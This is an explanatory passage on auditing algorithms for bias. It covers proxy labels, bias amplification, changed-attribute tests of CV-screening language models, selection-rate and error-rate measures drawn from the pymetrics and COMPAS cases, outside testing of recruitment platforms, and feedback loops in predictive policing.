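*G* is the amount by which *Z* reduces the squared error on the proxy, so it is never negative. If the complex model's predictions move in the opposite direction to the true outcome among people with the same *X*, the covariance is negative and the right-hand side is positive. The complex model then predicts the true outcome less accurately, and *G* is larger the more *Z* helps with the proxy.

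The condition is simpler when *Z* is a single feature that changes the prediction by a constant amount per unit. The builder should then leave *Z* out if, given *X*, its correlation with the true outcome is zero or has the opposite sign to its correlation with the proxy. In the example, the neighbourhood is correlated positively with arrests and negatively with offending.

Adding *Z* hurts when its slopes for the true outcome and the proxy have opposite signs, but it can also hurt when the signs match. In this linear case, the formula implies that it hurts whenever the slope for the true outcome is less than half the slope for the proxy. If, among people with the same record, living in a heavily policed area raises the chance of arrest by 10 percentage points and the chance of offending by 4, the model should still ignore the neighbourhood. Extra features generally help, however, if the proxy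 differs from the true outcome only by random noise.

In practice, an auditor can calculate the correlation with the proxy but usually not the one with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. They had records of later arrests but not of later crimes, so they simulated crimes under different assumptions about neighbourhoods. A model using only age and past arrests predicted crime better than one that also used neighbourhood whenever people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record. The model with neighbourhood predicted better when those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. Which model is better therefore depends on an assumption that the simulation cannot test.

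Their second case used the health-care data that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had released, which included a measure of the true outcome. They trained two models to predict future medical costs. One used 150 features, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. Both models were still trained on the wrong label, but removing past costs made it harder for the smaller one to predict spending from anything except illness.

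The released data are a synthetic version of the original records. The researchers also removed costs and demographics together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. An auditor with some money can get better evidence for a particular system by measuring the true outcome for a few hundred people, even if that is too few to train a model. The auditor can then use those outcomes to compare versions of the model with and without each doubtful feature.

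### When the model's skew exceeds the data's

A model can also show a larger gap between groups than the data it learned from, which researchers call bias amplification:

amplification = gap in the model's predictions − gap in the labels

A model can widen a gap in its training data even when its code has no bugs. Suppose recruiters accepted 60% of men and 40% of women, and a model trained on their decisions has no useful information except sex. If it must answer yes or no, it will match the recruiters most often by accepting every man and rejecting every woman, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100. The model's underlying probabilities would still be 60% and 40%, so an auditor should measure the gap both before and after applying the cut-off that turns probabilities into decisions.

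Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used images to study when models amplify bias in their training data, in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They gave each image a class to predict, based on the object shown, and an artificial group, based on whether they had inverted the image. They controlled the bias in the data by inverting one class more often than the other. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. It was greatest early in training, before the models had learned to recognise the objects. Small and very large models amplified bias more than medium-sized ones, and beyond a certain point more training data reduced amplification.

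Real data can produce the same effect. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, trained models to mark short answers from California's eighth-grade science test, using human marks as labels. English learners who earned top marks were rare in the data. On all five questions tested, the models widened the gap in top marks between English learners and other students by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the existing gap. The researchers used only 1% of the training answers, to imitate tests with less data.

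They also split amplification into errors that an auditor can count. Suppose human markers give top marks to 30 of 100 fluent students and 10 of 100 English learners. The model wrongly promotes four fluent students and demotes three, but wrongly promotes only one learner and demotes three. That leaves 31 fluent students and 8 learners with top marks, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 23. Reading the three demoted learners' answers might show whether the model penalised their English when it should have marked only their science.

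An auditor can easily overstate how much a model amplifies bias by comparing its output with training data that doesn't match the prompts. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with the share in its training images. The model seemed to push occupations 12.6 percentage points further from an even split. But captions often mention gender when it is unusual for the job, and the study's prompts never did. For example, 68% of captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. When the study compared the output only with training images whose captions resembled the prompts and left out gender, the figure fell to 4.4 points.

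### Changing one attribute

In a changed-attribute test, the auditor makes two versions of each input that differ only in the signs of a protected attribute, and compares the model's outputs. Isley and colleagues define the measured bias as the average difference:

bias = E[*h*(application presented as a man's) − *h*(application presented as a woman's)]

Here *h* is the model's score. To see what this test detects, they added a known bias to real admissions scores, which run from 4 to 20. They raised men's scores by an average of *b* points and lowered women's by the same amount, then trained models on the altered scores. In theory, the test should then give:

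bias = baseline + 2*b* × 0.91

The 2*b* is the bias in the labels. The 0.91 measures how far changing the signs of gender in an application shifts the probability that it came from a man, given its embedding. If the embeddings contained no information about gender, the 0.91 would be zero instead, and the labels' bias could not show up in the test.

In the baseline, models trained on the original scores, with no added bias, rated the women's versions 0.64 points higher, with a margin of 0.56. This difference virtually disappeared when the researchers trained models with more information about applicants, including past academic performance that the embeddings had captured poorly, so it probably did not come from admissions officers favouring women. The researchers suggest that the embeddings missed some strengths more common among female applicants, and that the model used gender as a stand-in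 for them.

In a changed-attribute test, omitted information can therefore look just like label bias, or hide it. With a baseline of −0.64, the formula gives about zero when *b* is 0.35, though the labels would then favour men by 0.7 points. Isley and colleagues point out that omitted information could also explain Amazon's penalty for the word "women's".

This distinction affects the choice of remedy. One common fix is to score each application as both a man's and a woman's and take the average, which guarantees that the model passes the test. In this experiment, the fix adjusted for a preference for women that the admissions scores did not contain. The resulting classes had far fewer women and weaker academic records than those chosen with the researchers' method.

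That method, which the researchers call rubric embeddings, starts from what the decision-makers say they are looking for. Admissions staff helped to write 396 measures, covering areas such as coursework, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. A language model scored each application on every measure, and the researchers trained the admissions models on those scores alone. These models showed almost no bias in the changed-attribute test. Even when *b* was 2.5 and the models using ordinary embeddings put almost no women in the top 20%, the rubric models chose the most gender-balanced classes, with the highest original scores.

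An auditor can use a rubric to diagnose the cause of a gap without replacing the model. The auditor adds the rubric measures to the original inputs and leaves the labels unchanged. If the gap disappears, missing information is the more likely cause. If it persists, the auditor should suspect the labels and try a different label. The evidence so far comes from one master's programme and an artificial bias, and the "true" scores were human judgements. The researchers found no significant gender difference in those scores after adjusting for the rubric measures, but that check assumes the rubric is fair.

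### Language models that screen CVs

Researchers have used changed-attribute tests extensively on language models, and the results depend on the model and the task. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite fictitious candidates to a phone interview for real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each of the 24,024 pairs of candidates was identical except for a name more common among Black or white Americans. A second set of pairs tested gender. These are some of the gaps in invitation rates, in percentage points:

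| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, meant to make models behave better, first reversed the old bias and then moved models towards neutrality. This is plausible, but their panel has only one model from 2023, and they didn't test the effect of the training.

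A small average gap can hide a lot of inconsistency. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 points overall, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs, and many of those differences favoured the white name. An auditor should report both figures, because one applicant's gain doesn't make up for another's rejection over a name.

Keita and colleagues got the opposite result on gender with a different task. They took 2,484 résumés and made 12 versions of each, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated a salary for each version, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences by race were less consistent.

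Names explained only part of the salary gap. The male versions also had words such as "decisive" where the female ones had words such as "empathetic", reflecting how people often describe men and women differently. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers swapped the names and the descriptions separately. The male descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations tested, while the male name, title and pronouns clearly did so in four. An employer might reasonably care whether someone is a "technical lead" or a "people manager", so the full gap overstates the effect of gender alone.

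Other studies mostly find a preference for women in hiring decisions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study by Rozado that covered 22 models and 70 professions and found this preference in nearly all of them. Results can change again when characteristics such as gender and race are combined. Keita and colleagues cite a study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men.

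An employer therefore can't rely on a published result about language models in general, or even about the model it uses. The auditor should test the exact version with the employer's own prompt, real job descriptions and complete CVs, and should check every output that affects applicants. The auditor should also test any instruction not to discriminate. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple anti-discrimination instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job, and interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

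### When a model is less biased than people

Gao and colleagues compare their results with a field experiment in which large American companies contacted applicants with white-sounding names 1.6 percentage points more often than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was 0.14 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero. Llama-3.1-8B's gap was nearly twice as large as the companies'. But the companies and the models judged different applications for different jobs, so the comparison is only rough.

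The comparison works better if the recruiters and the model choose the same number of candidates from the same pool. If the recruiters chose 40% of men and 30% of women, and the model does the same, it may have copied them. A gap of 15 points would suggest amplification. A gap of 4 points would mean that the model chooses men and women at more similar rates, though not necessarily that it chooses better candidates.

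A model was able to improve on radiologists' judgements of knee X-rays because its labels came from patients. Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained the model to predict how much pain patients reported, instead of the severity that radiologists saw. Black patients reported more pain than white patients. The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the difference, while the model's predictions from the same X-rays accounted for 43%.

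A model trained on biased human decisions, like the rubric models, can sometimes be less biased than those decisions. This works when the prejudice is against the group itself and the inputs describe people's qualifications but reveal little about their group. It works less well when the prejudice concerns the qualifications. Isley and colleagues also tested labels that favoured applicants with degrees in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still selected more balanced classes than the ordinary models, but the quality of those classes fell as the bias grew, because the rubric measured degree subject.

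## Measuring outcomes for different groups

Even after tracing a bias to its source, an auditor has to count what happened to people in each group to learn how many it affects. The arithmetic is simple, but the result can change completely depending on which decisions the auditor counts together and which kind of error matters most.

### Comparing selection rates

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable result, such as an interview. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate among the groups. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whether intended or not.

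With few applicants, a low ratio can be bad luck. If a company interviews 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.7, but three more interviews for women would have closed the gap. Auditors therefore also use the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap between two selection rates by the gap that chance would typically produce:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate of both groups combined. If both groups had the same chance of selection, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. For the 40 applicants above, *z* is about 1, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 50% and 48% give a *z* of 2.8 but a ratio of 0.96. That gap is probably real but too small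 to breach the four-fifths rule, so an auditor needs both calculations.

The auditor must also decide which applicants to count together. Suppose a company uses one vendor's tool to screen applicants for two jobs:

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 1.00 | 0 |
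| Both jobs pooled | 360 of 600 (60%) | 340 of 600 (57%) | 0.94 | 1.2 |

For job 1, *p* is 340/600, or 0.57, and the denominator is 0.054, so *z* is 0.20/0.054, or about 3.7. The tool clearly fails the four-fifths rule for that job. The disparity disappears in the pooled figures because most of the Black applicants applied for job 2, where the tool passes both groups at the same rate.

Pooling results across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any one job. Suppose an employer accepts 80% of both white and Black applicants for one job and 20% of both for another. If 400 of 500 white applicants apply for the first job and 400 of 500 Black applicants apply for the second, with the rest of each group applying for the other job, the pooled acceptance rates are 68% and 32%, a ratio of 0.47. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each job before combining the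 results.

### How pymetrics built and tested its models

The hiring vendor pymetrics is an example of what pooling can hide. For each client, the company assembled three sets of data from its psychological games and used two of them to train a model. The "in group" was the employer's own high performers. The "out group" came from pymetrics' database of past players and stood in for the applicant pool. The model, a support vector machine, looked for the boundary that best separated the two groups. The version that Wilson and colleagues audited used 64 features of how people played.

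The third set, the "bias group", typically held more than 10,000 past players who had given their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group. Staff tried different combinations of features and looked for a model that predicted well and passed people from each group at similar rates. They tested the final model with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, because a model can pass the four-fifths rule at one cut-off and fail it at another. If no model passed, they could go back to the employer and reconsider who counted as a high performer.

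The auditors agreed five questions with the company in advance:

- Did the code calculate the impact ratio correctly?
- Did the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could skewed training data get past the test?
- Could an employee release an unfair model?
- Could the way staff prepared the data make the test misleading?

The company paid the university through a grant before it saw the results, and had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly.

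To answer the third question, the auditors fed the program manipulated in-group data, as a dishonest employer might. Every path through the code still ended at the fairness test. On the fourth, they found that a data scientist could upload a model without testing it, though a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist guarded against this. They also found that the pattern of missing game data differed between racial groups. The company filled these gaps with median values, and the model still passed when the auditors filled them in other ways.

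The audit left out three things that later mattered: combinations of race and sex, the company's yearly tests on real applicants, and whether the bias group resembled the people applying for any particular job. The auditors had agreed not to examine the first two and had no direct way to check the third. A model could therefore pass the bias test on 10,000 past players but fail it on the job's actual applicants.

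### Four million applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied those applicants in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using records obtained from pymetrics. The records cover 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto the findings.

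When the researchers pooled all the applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio was about 0.90, so the vendor as a whole passed, as it had in the company's own earlier analysis. The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race:

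| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions (after correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The correction is needed because running hundreds of tests will produce some alarms by chance. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the positions from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. With 100 positions, it compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.0005, the second smallest with 0.001, the tenth smallest with 0.005, and so on. It then flags every position up to the last one whose *p*-value is within its limit. On average, no more than about 5%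 of the flagged positions should be false alarms.

The uncorrected figure is also useful, because a regulator who picks one employer's job in advance runs only one test and needs no correction. For claims about how common adverse impact is across the vendor's positions, 10.6% is safer.

If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have passed. The figures were worse for combinations of race and sex, with about 44% of applications from Black women going to positions that had adverse impact against them. Part of that increase comes from the method, because the most selected of eight smaller groups will usually have a higher selection rate than the most selected of four larger ones.

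The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions. In the paper, 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications, and the share of applicants is 31%. The summary also claims that the tools increase racial bias, but the data can't establish this because nobody knows how the same employers would have screened the same people without the tools.

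The 2021 audit covered only the tests before deployment, so these results don't contradict it. But the company also told the auditors that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. Given the 2026 results, a new auditor should start with the records of those retests.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position, although New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers. Their study is limited to one vendor, whose games may not resemble CV screening. They counted any score above 0.5 as a pass, although some employers used finer tiers. They also don't know whom the employers finally hired. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law.

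### Rejection by every employer

A ratio for each position cannot show whether the same people are rejected from every position they apply to. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. The average rejection rate was about 42%, so if the four decisions were independent, about 3% (0.42⁴) would be rejected from all four. The researchers calculated a more exact baseline using each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate was significantly above it for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and the models rejected 4% of them, or about 20 people, from all ten.

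Pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them. Different models often gave similar weight to the same results, and 42 models served more than one company. Someone rejected by one of those 42 models would get the same score at any other company that used it.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere closely matched what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be specific to relying on one vendor. However, Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers that don't share a tool should tend to reject some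 of the same people.

The researchers also ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and each applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when simulated applicants applied only to positions that had attracted similar people, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Whether these rejections were unfair depends on whether the games predict job performance, and the study had no data on that. An auditor of a vendor can still report the share of applicants rejected by every employer they applied to, next to the share expected if employers decided independently. That requires an identifier that links each person's applications across employers, which an auditor working for a single employer won't have.

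### When group membership is unknown

About 62% of the applicants in the pymetrics data did not identify themselves as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. The company had told the 2021 auditors that over 75% of players filled in its demographic survey, but each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data made them undercount adverse impact. They probably did undercount the people affected, but the adverse impact ratios could be too high or too low if people who withhold their race pass at a different rate from those who disclose it.

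An auditor can calculate how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose 500 people apply for a job:

| Race given | Applicants | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| White | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| Black | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| None | 100 | 50 (50%) |

Among people who gave their race, the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white one is 0.83. To simplify the arithmetic, the auditor can assume that everyone who gave no answer is either Black or white. The lowest possible ratio comes from counting the 50 nonrespondents who failed as Black and the 50 who passed as white. The selection rates are then 50/150 for Black people and 230/350 for white people, a ratio of 0.51. Counting those who passed as Black and those who failed as white gives the highest possible ratio, with rates of 100/150 and 180/350 and a ratio of 1.30. The true ratio lies between 0.51 and 1.30, so the auditor can't tell which group had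 the higher selection rate.

Outside information can narrow the range. Suppose the employer's separate diversity records show that 25 of the 100 are Black, without identifying them. If all 25 failed, the ratio is 0.65, and if all 25 passed, it is 1.10. The range still includes 0.8, but the ratio drops below 0.8 only if 8 or fewer of the 25 passed, a pass rate of 32% or less. Black applicants who gave their race passed at 50%, so the auditor can report that the tool meets the rule unless those who withheld it did much worse. The auditor could test that with a short follow-up survey of a random sample of the 100.

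These ranges show only the effect of missing answers, so the auditor should also run the z-test at each end. Most answers are missing in the pymetrics data, so the widest range would rule out almost nothing. Auditors sometimes estimate race from names and addresses instead, but Bommasani and colleagues had no names. Auditors who use this method should first check the estimates on people who did give their race.

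### Error rates and the COMPAS dispute

Selection rates ignore whether the decisions were right. If the auditor knows what happened to people afterwards, other measures become available. For a tool that labels defendants as low or high risk, they are:

- The false positive rate is the share labelled high-risk among people with no new arrest.
- The false negative rate is the share labelled low-risk among people with a new arrest.
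- The positive predictive value is the share with a new arrest among people labelled high-risk.
- Calibration, as in the health-care study, means equal outcomes at the same score, which here are equal rates of new arrests.

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool that Coston tested. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. They counted medium and high scores together as high-risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* contains the counts:

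| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, labelled low-risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, labelled high-risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, labelled low-risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, labelled high-risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk label as white defendants who stayed out of trouble. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same for both groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both were right, and the table supports this.

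*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset. The mistake inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. It affects the predictive values but hardly changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

The two sides could not both have had what they wanted. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will be arrested again. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. Suppose also that in each group, a tool gives a high-risk label to 80% of the people who will be arrested again, and 80% of its high-risk labels are correct.

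In group A, the tool correctly labels 400 people as high-risk. These are 80% of its high-risk labels, so the other 100 labels are wrong. Group A has 500 people with no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 20%. In group B, the tool correctly labels 160 people as high-risk and wrongly labels 40 of the 800 with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 5%.

If the tool wrongly labelled 160 people in group B as high-risk instead of 40, the group's false positive rate would rise to 20%. But only half of the high-risk labels in group B would then be correct, compared with 80% in group A, so a judge would have to interpret the same label differently for each group.

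Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship. If *p* is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never gives a wrong high-risk label. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cut-off, so moving the cut-off would not have ended the dispute.

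A tool can be calibrated across groups defined by one characteristic but not by another. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A judge who read the scores the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Choosing between the measures

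The auditor should start from what the decision does to people. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high-risk label brings a longer sentence. The false positive rate measures the harm of such a policy directly, because among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra 12 months, the difference is about 2.6 months more for Black defendants (12 × 0.214).

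If a high-risk label brings help, such as drug treatment, the more serious error is to miss someone who needs it, so the auditor should compare false negative rates across groups. If officials use the score itself to weigh risks case by case, a given score needs to mean the same level of risk in every group, so calibration matters more.

False positive rates depend on who else is in the data, though, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal rates as a measure of fairness at all. Suppose a tool wrongly labels as high-risk 100 of the 500 people in group A who have no new arrest, a false positive rate of 20%. Police then begin arresting many more people in group A for trivial offences, and 500 of them get a low-risk label and have no new arrest. The rate falls to 10%, because the 100 wrong labels are now spread over 1,000 people, even though the tool treats the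 original defendants exactly as before. An auditor who compares these rates should also check whether the groups entered the data in the same way.

All of these measures except the selection rate also treat the recorded outcome as the truth, though arrests partly reflect where police look for crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports racial bias in the COMPAS dataset, which models such as COMPAS amplify. Even if error rates on such data were equal across groups, people who behave the same way could still be treated differently.

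Employers don't observe how rejected applicants would have performed, so auditors usually can't calculate a hiring tool's error rates. This is one reason audits of hiring tools mostly rely on selection rates. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Comparing how well hired women and men perform can mislead an auditor about whether the company held them to the same standard. If the women perform better on average, the company may have set a higher standard for women, but *Testing discrimination in practice* explains that the same result can arise under a single standard if more of the women were far above it. The auditor should compare women and men who only just met the standard.

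The auditor should choose the main measure in advance, just as with the threshold, then explain the choice and publish the raw counts so that others can calculate other measures. Adding more measures does not remove the need to choose. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, because two groups can still differ in some way that none of the criteria covers.

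### Testing from outside

An uninvited auditor has no applicant log and has to generate or collect results, for example by simulating users. In 2012, the *Wall Street Journal* found that the website of Staples, an office-supplies chain, stored each visitor's location in a small file on the visitor's computer. Reporters changed that file to mimic a customer in each of the 42,000 US postcodes and recorded the prices. Most of the price differences could be explained by whether a rival had a shop within about 20 miles, but the postcodes that got discounts were also wealthier on average. Because the reporters controlled the location, they could show that it changed the price, though they could not show how many real customers paid more.

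Auditors can also use simulated accounts to test whether a site passes on private information. The auditor creates two identical sets of accounts and has one set visit a sensitive site, such as a health website. Both sets then browse other sites, and the auditor trains a classifier to predict which set an account belongs to from the pages it was shown. If the classifier does clearly better than chance, information about the visit must have influenced what the accounts saw. If it doesn't, the information may still have leaked without a visible effect. Platforms often detect and block fake accounts, which limited one study of Airbnb hosts to five cities. A platform might also quietly treat such accounts differently, which would invalidate the results.

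Donated data come from real users, who might install a browser extension that records what a site shows them or pass on records they have requested from a company. Such data can prove that particular people got particular results and capture differences in behaviour that a simulated account would miss. They rarely show the cause, because the donors differ in many ways. Volunteers are also unrepresentative. If 200 rejected applicants donate their letters, the auditor cannot calculate a selection rate without knowing who else applied and who passed.

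Paired applications, which differ only in a sign of race or sex, are better evidence of cause. Since each pair shares a CV, the auditor should look at the pairs that got different answers. If only the white-named applicant passed in *b* pairs and only the Black-named applicant in *c* pairs, then:

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

With 40 pairs of the first kind and 20 of the second, *z* is 2.6, so the imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. This shows that the tool responds to the name. Like the changed-attribute tests described earlier, this test does not measure the selection rates of real applicants, whose CVs differ in more than names.

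A single pair proves little if the tool scores the same CV differently each time. The campaign group Privacy International tested this in early 2026, as it reports in *Humanless Resources*, by opening free trial accounts as an employer on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), the researchers posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members then applied to every listing for one of the jobs, first with a CV they had written and then with one from ChatGPT.

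On Talenteria, the same human-written CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal job and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist job. Scores also varied when the researchers submitted one CV ten times to a single listing. On Manatal, eight of ten identical technologist applications scored 28% and the other two scored differently.

The researchers then set Talenteria to reject applicants who scored below 6. Two of the ten identical legal applications scored below 6, but the platform left both uncategorised. It rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. An auditor should therefore check what the system did with each applicant as well as the score it gave.

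The CVs written by ChatGPT generally scored higher than the human-written ones, even though they contained unfilled placeholders where a degree should have been. The researchers had given ChatGPT the text of the job listing, so its CVs repeated the employer's words, and the platforms may have rewarded that match more than who wrote them. Privacy International also reports a gap of 3.67 points on Talenteria, but this exaggerates the difference because it compares the best AI-written score with the worst human-written one.

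The tests used trial accounts, involved two people and two jobs, and did not compare groups. They show that the two platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, were inconsistent at the time. Talenteria (2026) acknowledged in its reply that AI scores may vary somewhat, and said it had since updated its models and scoring and now let recruiters override a score. Manatal did not respond.

The results also help with planning a test for bias. A range like the one for the legal job suggests that scores for identical CVs have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 points, so two copies of the same CV will often differ by 0.7. If the platform marked women down by 0.3 points, the penalty would be impossible to detect in one pair. Across 100 pairs, it would be easy to detect, because the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.07. The auditor should submit the pairs within a few days and in random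 order, because Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, and a change of model during the test could be mistaken for a difference between men and women.

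## Testing for feedback loops between the model and its users

Selection rates and error rates describe a system over one period. When people act on a model's outputs, they change what happens and what gets recorded, and those records may train the next version, which creates a feedback loop. In the sales-job example, managers may give more training to new staff with high scores, who then earn better ratings. Recruiters who look at rankings all day may start to share the model's preferences. An auditor who tests the model only once, before launch, can't observe these effects.

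### When a model decides where people look

When a model trained on arrest records is used to direct police patrols, the patrols produce more records from the same places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to derive the long-run effect of this feedback.

In a thought experiment, an urn holds 60 red balls for past incidents in district A and 40 black balls for past incidents in district B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

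Suppose the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either district. The patrols should then split evenly, but nothing in the process moves them towards an even split. In the long run, district A's share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40. About 95% of runs end between 50% and 69%, and the average is 60%, the same as the starting share, so on average the initial imbalance never shrinks. If the urn starts with only 6 red and 4 black balls, the average is still 60%, but about 95% of runs end between 30% and 86%, so chance results in the first few patrols can decide the outcome.

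Small differences in crime between districts lead to much larger differences in patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B, district B eventually gets all the patrols, when it should get about 52%.

A feedback loop can take a very long time to skew patrols. By a rough calculation from the same model, an urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour needs about 68,000 patrols, on average, to reach a 60:40 split. Larger differences in crime speed this up, as does training only on recent data, which makes each new discovery a larger share of the records. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each round. Within 1,000 days, nearly all patrols went to the district with the most drug crime, which should have received 57% of them.

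Residents' reports of crime reduce the problem because they don't depend directly on where officers are. If reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the Oakland district about 60% of patrols instead of 57%. This assumes that people in both districts report crime at the rate it happens, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

Their correction gives each discovery less weight the more often police patrol the area. Suppose police make 900 patrols in district A and find 90 crimes, and make 100 patrols in district B and find 10. Judging by the raw counts, A appears to have nine times as much crime. Dividing each count by the district's share of patrols gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100, so the districts look the same. With this correction, the simulated urn settled near the right split. An implementation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, also improved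 when the researchers filtered its input in an equivalent way, though its predictions remained noisy.

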